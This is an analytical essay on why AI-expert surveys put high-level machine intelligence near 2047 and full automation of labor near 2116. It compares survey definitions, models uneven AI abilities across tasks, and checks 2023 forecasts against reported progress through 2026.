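| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | A 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times the cost of human labor | Panel of AI experts | 2050, if before 2100 |
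| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | The whole job of an AI researcher | Excluded | The best human researchers | – | The post's six authors | 2027 |
| The same forecast | All white-collar work | Excluded | Top human experts | – | The same people | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

### Most professions, or all of them

Mentioning jobs does not always push forecasts into the next century. Müller and Bostrom asked about professions, and the median response was 2040, less than thirty years after the survey. The sample partly explains this early date. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the groups interested in AGI, who supplied over 40% of the responses, gave the earliest dates.

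Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, surveyed a more conventional set of experts, mainly about which occupations were at risk of automation. The survey, published in 2018, also included a question on HLMI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the median answer was 2065 among 200 authors from AI conferences, 2061 among 101 experts from robotics and electrical engineering, and 2039 among 548 people who had read an online article about a poker-playing AI. Although the experts were considering the automation of jobs in the same survey, their HLMI dates were close to the 2061 that AI Impacts had obtained in 2016.

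However, "most professions" is a much easier standard than "all occupations". Müller and Bostrom's respondents could leave out surgeons, AI researchers and any other job they thought especially hard to automate, whereas the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) depends on the hardest job. Their result is therefore evidence against the idea that mentioning jobs is enough to produce late dates, but not against the idea that thinking about the last job to be automated produces them.

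### From 90% to 99%

Gruetzemacher and colleagues came closest to measuring how much time automating the last tasks would add. They asked when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. Each respondent gave dates for all three shares, in the fixed-probabilities format. The table shows the median number of years from 2018.

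| Chance | 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 28.5 | 50 | 99 |

In a separate question, the median estimate was that AI could already do 21.5% of tasks in 2018. Respondents therefore expected AI to take 25 years to go from about a fifth of tasks to 90%, and another 25 years to reach 99%.

The true median for 99% may be somewhat later still, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues took answers of more than 5,000 years to mean "never" and left them out of the calculation. Fifteen of the 164 respondents gave such an answer for 99%, compared with six for 90%. On the other hand, the order of the questions may have raised the 99% answers. Respondents went through the thresholds in ascending order, so someone who had just written "25 years" for 90% knew the next number should be larger and could easily have doubled it.

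These dates are for collections of specialized systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked when a single, broadly capable system could do the same work. Requiring a single system raised the median for 90% of tasks from 25 to 32.5 years and left the median for 99% at 50. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey may have assumed that an occupation needs one machine that can do everything in it, but that separate machines could handle separate tasks. These results suggest that such an assumption would add years to their forecasts rather than half a century.

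The 2018 answers also help interpret the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the raw medians in the same format were 40 years for HLMI (2056) and 90 years for FAOL (2106). The HLMI date falls between the 2018 survey's dates for 90% of tasks (2043) and 99% of tasks (2068), but it should be later than both because HLMI covers every task.

A rough calculation shows what share of the work each date might represent. Between 90% and 99%, the share of work that machines cannot do falls from 10% to 1% in 25 years. If it always fell tenfold every 25 years, machines would be able to do about 97% of tasks by 2056 and 99.9% by 2093. By 2106, only about six of the 18,797 tasks in the O*NET database would remain. By this estimate, the HLMI group forecast when machines would do nearly all tasks, and the FAOL group forecast when they would do all but a handful.

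Nobody asked respondents about shares above 99%, so the later part of this calculation is only illustrative. The two surveys also reached different people. Over a quarter of the 2018 respondents came from a conference on human-level AI, and they expected to wait roughly half as long for 99% of tasks as comparable people at the other conferences. Without them, the 99% date would probably be later, and 2056 would look even earlier for "every task" by comparison.

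### People who see only one threshold

The survey by Zhang and colleagues challenges this interpretation. They also used a threshold of about 90%, but their respondents did not give a correspondingly early date.

They defined human-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. "Economically relevant" meant the tasks listed in O*NET. They asked respondents to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for humans, and the definition did not include cost. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2060.

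Zhang and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2016 answers on HLMI with their own method, which takes the medians of the fitted curves' shape and scale parameters, and got 2058. The forecast wait was therefore nearly the same for HLMI in 2016 (42 years) as for the lower standard of just over 90% of paid tasks, regardless of cost, in 2019 (41 years).

The 2019 respondents' other forecasts suggest that they were more optimistic about AI than the 2016 respondents, so greater pessimism probably did not hide the effect of the easier definition. They gave earlier dates for 13 of the 18 specific achievements in both surveys. For a novel that reaches the *New York Times* best-seller list, the date moved from 2059 to 2034. These forecasts moved earlier even though the 2019 question required someone to achieve the milestone and make it public, whereas the 2016 question required only that it be feasible.

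Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between respondents' dates for human-level machine intelligence and their dates for specific achievements. Many respondents may have had a general sense of when AI would "arrive" and given that date without paying much attention to the exact definition. In the 2018 survey, by contrast, respondents saw three thresholds in turn, which made the differences hard to ignore.

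The two surveys also differ on nearly the same milestone. For around 90% of tasks, respondents expected to wait 25 years in 2018 and 41 in 2019. Much of this difference probably comes from the question format. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used only fixed probabilities, while Zhang and colleagues divided their respondents between the two formats and found, as AI Impacts had, that fixed probabilities lead to earlier dates. Their coefficient of −0.57 corresponds to a wait about 43% shorter, not 57% as they report, because it is on a logarithmic scale. If 41 years is the geometric mean of the waits under the two formats, the respondents given fixed probabilities expected to wait about 31 years, which is much closer to 25.

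Zhang and colleagues also repeated the original "every task" question with people who had taken the 2016 survey. Among the 49 whose answers could be matched to their earlier ones, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, although the change was not statistically significant. In 2019, people asked about every task therefore gave a date 16 years later than people asked about just over 90% of tasks.

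That difference is in the expected direction, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the two definitions went to different populations rather than to random halves of one sample. The returning respondents had already given a slightly later date than the 2016 sample as a whole (2062 against 2058). With only 49 people, a few unusual answers could also account for much of the difference.

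The comparison between 2016 and 2019 makes it harder to attribute the gap between HLMI and FAOL to strict definitions alone. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also saw only one of the two thresholds. If people who see only one threshold barely change their forecasts when the standard drops from every task to 90% of tasks, respondents are unlikely to have given much later dates for FAOL just because "all occupations" sounded stricter. The questions about particular jobs, which they answered before forecasting FAOL, are a more likely cause.

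### Asking what experts will agree on

LEAP defines AGI in terms of both tasks and occupations. In every primarily non-physical occupation, a commercially available AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

This definition is stricter than requiring 90% of non-physical tasks pooled across occupations, because success at accounting cannot offset failure at law. But it is much easier to meet than FAOL. It excludes manual work such as plumbing and surgery, and the system could still be unable to do up to a tenth of the tasks in every other occupation. A machine that costs three times as much as a lawyer could count as AGI under this definition, but it would not satisfy either AI Impacts definition.

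The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

The condition matters for comparisons with other surveys. With an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. Linear interpolation between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 puts this at about 2057. The date is approximate because it combines medians from two separate answers. The AI Impacts forecasts don't need this adjustment because the fitted curves assume the milestone will eventually arrive.

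The institute asked the panelists only indirectly when such a system would exist. They estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which this would happen. The institute uses such questions to score and reward forecasts about things that are hard to measure.

A similar, earlier LEAP question drew criticism. In the first round, in 2025, panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress best matched a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. The institute presented the average prediction for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The online critique *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote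 may think the candidate almost certain to win. The institute then revised its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The 2026 question avoids that mistake because panelists gave an actual probability that a majority would agree. However, agreement and achievement can still come at different times. They would almost coincide for a volcanic eruption, an example from the critique, because nearly all volcanologists would accept that it had happened. AGI is less clear-cut. In reply to the critique, one of the institute report's authors said that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025, while the critic regarded the same scenario as close to AGI or AGI outright. If panelists disagree this much about existing systems, a majority might recognize AGI years before or after it meets the definition.

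The institute's own descriptions of the milestone vary. In a footnote to its summary of the results, the institute describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the full definition.

### AI research as the first job to go

Lifland and colleagues give much earlier dates for demanding milestones. They all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development. They describe this milestone as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work, will arrive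 before 2028.

The main evidence for these dates comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4%.

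Lifland and colleagues then projected the trend in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI systems' research judgment in a straight line gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Extrapolating AI companies' reports of how much AI helps their staff gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 figure gives a median of February 2027. They say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt any would undermine the main conclusions.

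These forecasts reverse the order of events in the AI Impacts surveys, where the automation of AI research came after HLMI. Lifland and colleagues expect AI research to be automated early and the rest of white-collar work to follow soon after, because automated researchers would speed up the development of better AI. If the job that many researchers in 2023 thought hardest to automate is one of the first to be automated, it gives no reason to forecast full automation decades after HLMI.

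However, the AI Futures Project forecasts do not give another date for FAOL, because neither milestone includes manual work. They also come from a few people who work together and share a model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among hundreds of independent respondents would be.

### How closely dates follow definitions

When the same people forecast several milestones, they usually give later dates for the more demanding ones. The respondents in 2018 expected AI to handle 99% of tasks 25 years after it handles 90%, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI to master research before it masters all white-collar work.

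This pattern does not hold between sources. Automating all white-collar work to the standard of top experts is harder than doing 90% of the tasks in each non-physical occupation at the 90th percentile. Yet the AI Futures Project gives the harder milestone about even odds of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's experts put the easier one around the middle of the century. The two forecasts were made only six months apart. METR's new evidence explains some of the difference, and the choice of forecasters probably explains much of the rest. The definitions cannot explain it, because they would lead us to expect the AI Futures Project's date to be the later one.

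Comparing one survey's date with another's is therefore a risky way to estimate the effect of a definition. The median dates from outside the AI Impacts surveys are all 2076 or earlier, but they don't show that FAOL's 2116 is an outlier, because none of them is for *all* occupations, including manual ones. The closest question, put to respondents in 2018, was about 99% of paid tasks, and at least one in eleven of them thought AI would never reach that level.

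Only AI Impacts has randomly assigned people to questions about either tasks or occupations. LEAP would be a good place to repeat the comparison, since it regularly surveys a large panel. In reply to the critique of the first round, the institute's author said that LEAP includes tests of framing, promised to publish more about them and invited suggestions for further experiments.

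## Does the unevenness of AI abilities explain the gap?

AI systems can be far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others, which researchers call jaggedness. This could also explain the gap, since machines may overtake people at most tasks early and at a few very late, and the question about occupations may make respondents think of the late ones. Unlike respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), those asked about full automation of labor (FAOL) had just named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do.

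Unlike an explanation based only on wording, this one includes the prediction that machines will master some work decades after the rest. Results from the three years since the 2023 survey help show how uneven AI abilities are and whether researchers could tell in advance which work would be hard.

### Both dates wait for the hardest task

Uneven abilities alone cannot produce the gap, because they delay both milestones. If machines can do everything except repair pipes in old houses by 2040, but cannot do that until 2116, then HLMI and full automation both arrive in 2116. A forecaster who expects abilities to stay very uneven should give a late date whichever question they are asked. Random assignment should have put similar numbers of such forecasters in the two groups.

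The explanation therefore also has to assume that respondents judge "every task" from the tasks that come to mind, most of which are typical. The size of the resulting error depends on how uneven AI abilities are. If machines mastered all tasks within the same five years, someone who judged from a typical task could be wrong about HLMI by at most five years. If a few tasks take a century longer than the rest, judging this way makes the HLMI forecast a century too early.

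### A model with a thousand tasks

A simple model shows how uneven abilities would have to be. It is purely illustrative, since nobody knows the real distribution of task dates.

Let the dates at which machines overtake people follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on 2035, with a standard deviation σ of 10 years. Machines then overtake people at about two thirds of all tasks between 2025 and 2045. The expected date for the hardest of n tasks is

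2035 + σ · e(n),

where e(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For four draws it is 1.03, and for a thousand it is 3.24.

Suppose HLMI respondents think of four tasks and forecast when AI will be able to do the hardest, while FAOL respondents make the same forecast for the hardest of a thousand tasks.

| What the forecaster considers | e(n) | Date if σ is 10 years | Date if σ is 31 years |
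|---|---|---|---|
| One typical task | 0 | 2035 | 2035 |
| The hardest of 4 tasks | 1.03 | 2045 | 2067 |
| The hardest of 1,000 tasks | 3.24 | 2067 | 2136 |

With a standard deviation of 10 years, the two groups' dates are 22 years apart, about a third of the actual gap of 69 years. The difference is always 2.21 times the standard deviation, so the standard deviation would have to be about 31 years to produce the full gap.

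A spread that wide gives the right gap, but it makes both dates 20 years too late. To get 2047 and 2116, the center of the distribution has to move back to 2015. Machines would then have been better and cheaper than people at half of all tasks in 2015, and at about 60% by the 2023 survey. Few AI researchers would have agreed. The conference attendees whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed in 2018 thought that AI could do about a fifth of paid tasks.

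The required spread is smaller under other assumptions about which tasks respondents consider. If HLMI respondents consider a single typical task, the required standard deviation is 21 years. If FAOL respondents find the hardest of the 18,797 tasks in the O*NET database, rather than the hardest of a thousand, it is 23 years. With both changes, it is 17 years.

That is still rather high. The 2018 respondents' dates for 90% and 99% of paid tasks imply a standard deviation of 12 to 17 years, so even the top of that range barely meets the lowest requirement. The dates would also be wrong, because a forecaster who judged by a typical task would have put HLMI around 2028, when the 2018 respondents expected machines to be able to do half of paid work.

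### How far apart were the 39 tasks?

The forecasts for the survey's 39 tasks measure more directly how uneven researchers expected progress to be. Grace and colleagues report that all but six of the tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Nearly half had an even chance by 2028, including fine-tuning an open-source language model and building a website that handles payments. The other six were expected to take from just over ten years to 27 years to reach an even chance.

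The standard deviation of the dates is between about 5 and 7.5 years, wherever they fall within those limits. In the model, that produces a gap of 11 to 17 years.

The true spread of task dates is probably wider than the survey's. Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 edition, including any they thought AI had already achieved, but no forecast could be earlier than the survey itself, which compresses the early end of the range. The late end is uncertain too, because the 39 tasks are not a random sample of human work and probably don't include the hardest task in the economy.

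Using a bell curve also weakens this explanation, because it makes tasks with extremely long waits very rare. Waits may instead vary by multiples, so that a hard task takes several times as long as a typical one. In a log-normal version of the model, a typical task might be 13 years away, with one standard deviation multiplying or dividing the wait by 1.84. The hardest of four tasks is then typically 24 years away and the hardest of a thousand 93 years away. These match the survey's figures for HLMI and FAOL because both parameters were chosen to fit them, but the spread is realistic. Among the 39 tasks, the median wait was about five years and 33 tasks were within ten years, so one standard deviation is roughly a factor of two.

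The first parameter fits less well. With a typical wait of five years, the hardest of four tasks is 10 years away and the hardest of a thousand is about 45 years away. This version reproduces the fourfold difference in waiting times, but it gives a gap of only 35 years and puts HLMI in 2033. A defender could reply that the standard for the 39 tasks was easier because it ignored running costs. It is unclear whether that would lengthen a typical wait from five years to thirteen.

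The larger problem is that this explanation assumes people judge "every task" from typical ones. The 2023 forecast put HLMI 24 years away, later than 38 of the 39 tasks. Someone who saw four of those tasks at random and answered with the forecast for the hardest would have said 13 or 14 years on average. HLMI respondents must have allowed for work much harder than the examples, even if not enough of it. The task dates also barely moved between 2022 and 2023, while the HLMI date moved by more than a decade.

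### Did researchers know what was hard?

Respondents asked about FAOL may have been looking for the work that is hardest to automate, but that improves their forecasts only if they can tell which work that is. We can check this for several tasks against what has happened since October 2023.

Of the 39 tasks, the one researchers expected to take longest was in mathematics. A machine had to solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further input from people. The Millennium problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Researchers in 2023 gave an even chance of success by 2050. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem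 on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in September 2026. He adds that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The forecast was thus about 24 years too late, and researchers' forecasts had not become more accurate as the event approached. Todd reports that the median forecast for solving such a problem in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 was about 2054.

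The Putnam competition, a difficult annual math contest for undergraduates, was also on the list. In 2023, researchers expected AI to match the best entrants within ten years. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems. The best student had scored 90.

The best evidence on automating AI research comes from OpenAI, which is trying to do it. The September edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Replicating a published machine-learning study is a task of this type. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that system would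 also work under human supervision, so it might not meet the survey's requirement that machines be "unaided".

Physical tasks are harder to score. Saloky saw limited speed and dexterity in humanoid robots, so they probably can't fold laundry as fast as a clothing-store employee, let alone wire a house. But a laboratory might be able to build a more specialized machine within a year, which would be enough under the survey's definition.

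| Task or occupation | Year of a 50% chance, 2023 forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as fast as a store employee | By 2033 | Doubtful; robots on sale are still slow |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | By 2033 | Done by November 2025 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | Between 2034 and 2040 | Probably feasible; OpenAI reported success at similar work in September 2026 |
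| Wire a new house | 2040 | Probably not yet |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | Between 2042 and 2047 | Hundreds of open problems solved by October 2026; the task also includes choosing what to prove |
| Solve a long-standing open problem | 2050 | Done by October 2026 |
| AI researcher (whole occupation) | After 2050 | Not yet; Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that it will probably happen in 2027 |

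The predicted order is badly wrong for the hardest tasks. Researchers expected machines to wire houses ten years before solving a famous open problem, and to fold laundry a little before excelling at the Putnam. In both cases the mathematics came first. They also expected at least 17 years between the Putnam and the open problem, but the results in the table came less than a year apart. Todd made a similar mistake, giving only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

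One reason for the error may be that respondents ranked tasks by how hard they are for people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In this training, a model tries many solutions and the developers reward the successful ones. It works less well where success is vague or slow to confirm. Proving a theorem may take a mathematician years, but a machine can check a formal proof quickly. A robot learning to fold a towel has to finish each physical attempt before the result can be checked.

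The mathematics task, as worded, was also easier than it sounds, because a machine had to solve only one problem from a list. Its date therefore depended on the problem that turned out to be easiest for AI, while the date for HLMI depends on the hardest task. A respondent who forecast when one particular famous problem would be solved could have given too late a date even with a good sense of how hard that problem was.

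These results show that a researcher's opinion about which work will be automated last is a poor basis for a forecast, and FAOL respondents had to form that opinion just before giving their date. The results don't show that researchers were too optimistic about robots, because the forecast dates for folding laundry (2033) and wiring a house (2040) haven't passed.

### Other forecasts from the same period

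The mathematics forecast was unusually bad, but most of the errors were underestimates of AI progress. Todd compared several groups' predictions with actual progress over about 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much.

Some of the forecasts were far too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most forecasters on the same panel. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours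 and the median superforecaster said 3.5. According to Todd, models had already reached three hours in April, when the survey opened.

A different group did much better in a survey that Epoch AI reviewed. These 421 people, mostly early in their careers and recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, predicted AI's progress during 2025.

| Measure | Level when forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
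|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

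Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, using the same definition as AI Impacts. Those who expected it later predicted the benchmarks just as well, and if anything slightly better, so the group's accuracy gives little reason to favor 2030 over 2047. As Epoch AI points out, two people can agree on how fast scores will rise and disagree about how much the scores have to do with HLMI. Accuracy on measurable tasks is therefore little evidence that a forecaster knows how long AI will take to master the last, unmeasured ones.

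Todd's review has a similar limit. AI progressed faster on tests than people expected, but most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Slow adoption could explain this, or the tests could leave out the work that is still hard for AI.

### Unevenness within one job

AI research is a good place to look for such work. Respondents thought it was one of the hardest occupations to automate, and AI companies now measure it more closely than any other.

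In November 2026, the second edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported success rates for different tasks that OpenAI researchers give to coding agents. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a piece of work required both tasks, and the chances of success were independent, agents would complete it without help about 20% of the time, well below the 52% average of the two rates.

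The company's other figures allow a rough estimate of how much time a difference like this represents. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) therefore grew by factors of 2.9 and 3.6 in seven months. The odds for monitoring are about 11 times the odds for writing the serving code, so at that pace the harder kind of work would reach the easier kind's current success rate in 13 to 16 months.

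That is very short compared with 69 years. The estimate is crude, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone. A more serious limitation is that the figures cover only work that researchers chose to delegate. They leave out work that researchers considered hopeless or never thought of as a task, and a delay of decades would have to come from that work.

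The survey also requires machines to be cheaper than workers, which adds another kind of unevenness. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, for agents that assist a researcher rather than replace one. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, and prices for a given level of ability tend to fall, so cost is unlikely to delay full automation for long.

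METR has studied some of the work that is harder to delegate. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) estimate that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

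Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on work that is hard to score. But there is no trend comparable to the time horizons that we can use to predict when a model will be good at choosing a research direction, so judgment remains the part of the job most likely to be automated much later than the rest.

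Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks even the measurable part lags further behind than the benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that agents complete inside AI companies with the length extrapolated from test scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those measured at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

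A factor of 33 to 41 is a little over five doublings. If task lengths in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, real work would be only 18 or 19 months behind the tests. Naam disputes that condition because the length measured inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the extrapolations did between June and October. Four months is a short period to infer a trend from, but if the difference persists, the delay between doing well on tests and doing the job could become far longer than a year and a half.

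Current measurements support the claim that AI abilities are uneven, but give little support to the claim that the unevenness will last for many decades. In jobs where researchers can measure both the easy and the hard parts, AI's performance on the hard parts seems to be a year or two behind, but nobody has a good estimate of the lag in other jobs.

### What the early results mean for the two dates

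The breakthroughs in mathematics make 2047 look late for HLMI, but by less than one might expect. The date of HLMI depends on the hardest task, so progress on easier tasks does not change it. Even mastering the hardest task early usually changes it little, because other tasks are almost as hard. In the thousand-task model with a standard deviation of 10 years, machines master the last task in 2067. If they mastered that task tomorrow, the date would move to about 2064, and if they mastered the ten hardest, to about 2058.

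If researchers were too pessimistic about open problems because they underestimated AI progress as a whole, their dates for the remaining tasks are probably too late as well. Correcting for this might move the HLMI date even earlier. Todd's comparison supports this explanation for mathematics and software, but not yet for physical work, which HLMI also includes. Nothing in the table shows robots arriving ahead of schedule.

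The evidence matters more for the FAOL date because of the reasons people seem to have had for it. They most often named computing, mathematics and the sciences as the last fields to be automated, and AI has since advanced fastest in those fields. A researcher who put full automation in the next century because of AI research or mathematics would now need a different reason. Manual trades or work that depends on judgment could be that reason, but the researcher would need a new argument that either would delay full automation by many decades.

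How the gap changes depends on which kind of error the researchers made. If every task arrives 15 years sooner than they expected, both dates move by 15 years and the gap stays at 69 years. If progress is twice as fast as they expected, every wait is halved, and so is the gap. If the main error was about the jobs they expected to be automated last, the FAOL date should move much further than the HLMI date.

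The change between the last two surveys looks most like a proportional one. The gap shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023, but the wait for FAOL was 3.7 times the wait for HLMI in 2022 and 3.9 times in 2023. If a new survey put HLMI 10 years away and the ratio stayed at 3.9, FAOL would be 39 years away and the gap would be 29 years. The difference in how researchers treat tasks and occupations would not have changed, but the smaller gap would make it look as though they had begun to reconcile the two answers.

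## What does the gap mean for a single "human-level" threshold?

People who quote the 2023 survey usually give its date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but not its date for full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski looked at the first 20 papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the January 2024 preprint. Eleven gave no numbers from it, and two gave only narrower results, such as the risk of human extinction. Of the seven with a general forecast, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

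The sample is small, but if a coin toss had decided which date each of those six papers cited, all six would have cited the same one only about 3% of the time. The preprint's abstract gives both dates, so the people who wrote the six papers had probably seen both.

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, made the same choice in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The report contrasts technology executives who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five to ten years with the survey's 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, which it presents as the slower view. The 2047 date would have looked early beside the survey's date for full automation of labor.

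News outlets have taken different headline dates from the same survey. PYMNTS published *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, and Dominic Catacora published *AI Experts Predict 50% Chance that AI Will Automate All Human Jobs by 2116* (2024).

### What each date would justify

Suppose a health ministry is deciding how many surgeons to train. A student who starts medical school in 2026 at 20 will be 41 in 2047 and will retire in about 2071. If experts expect human-level AI by 2047, the ministry should seriously consider training fewer surgeons, because machines may well outperform this one for most of a career. The ministry can keep training as many as it does now if the expected date is 2116.

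Policy proposals can depend heavily on AGI arriving soon. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) urge the president of the European Commission to order a report on preparing for AGI, ideally to be delivered within six months. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that helped write the proposal, they define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. This standard is much easier to meet than HLMI or FAOL. Someone who treats all three as "human-level AI" could cite 2047 in support of the proposal or 2116 against it, although neither date is a forecast for AGI as the proposal defines it.

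The choice of date matters less when governments are preparing for a dangerous possibility. The forecasts give a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, and a 10% chance of something so disruptive is enough to justify a plan. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Gopal Sarma and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, make this case by comparing AGI with a conflict over Taiwan, which deserves a plan even if people think it unlikely. Decisions like how many surgeons to train are more sensitive to the date because training too many or too few does harm.

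### One combined forecast

Adamczewski deals with the gap by merging the two questions. He pools all the answers, weights tasks and occupations equally, and takes the median. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

He argues that one headline number will spread most widely whatever the researchers do, and that publishing two mostly helps readers choose the one that fits what they already believe. He would also rather people quoted two points on the curve than the year it reaches 50%. He suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103.

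One objection to combining the two sets of forecasts into a single "human-level" date is that it averages two meanings of the term. If a town asked half its residents when a new bridge would open to pedestrians and the other half when it would carry trains, the average of all the answers would not be a forecast of either event.

Adamczewski replies that scientists often combine things that are only partly alike. He adds that Grace and colleagues already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, so anyone who refuses to merge tasks with occupations should publish those formats separately too. But both formats describe the same event in the same words, whereas people disagree about whether "every task" and "all occupations" are the same event. Pooling is a sensible way to balance the effects of the two wordings if they describe the same event, but if many respondents took "task"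 narrowly, the pooled date of 2073 doesn't correspond to any particular event.

The combined date also depends on how the two questions are weighted. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so counting every respondent equally would give HLMI 69% of the weight and make the combined date earlier.

The combined forecast can also look more certain than it is. It takes 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for the published HLMI curve and almost 800 for FAOL. The range is narrower because Adamczewski uses medians, and merging two conflicting sets of answers doesn't make the respondents more certain. He addresses this by showing how much individual forecasts differ. For 2048, the middle half range from 1% to 60%.

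### Both dates, and no verdict

Grace and colleagues publish both dates and admit that they cannot explain the difference. Doing so reports what they measured and shows readers that a question about jobs produces a date 69 years later than a question about tasks, which should make them careful about relying on either date.

AI researchers may underestimate how much they disagree about when HLMI will exist. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher on this question. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% "not much". Yet in the fixed-probabilities format, close to a third gave a date for a 50% chance of HLMI that was less than 7 years away or more than 50.

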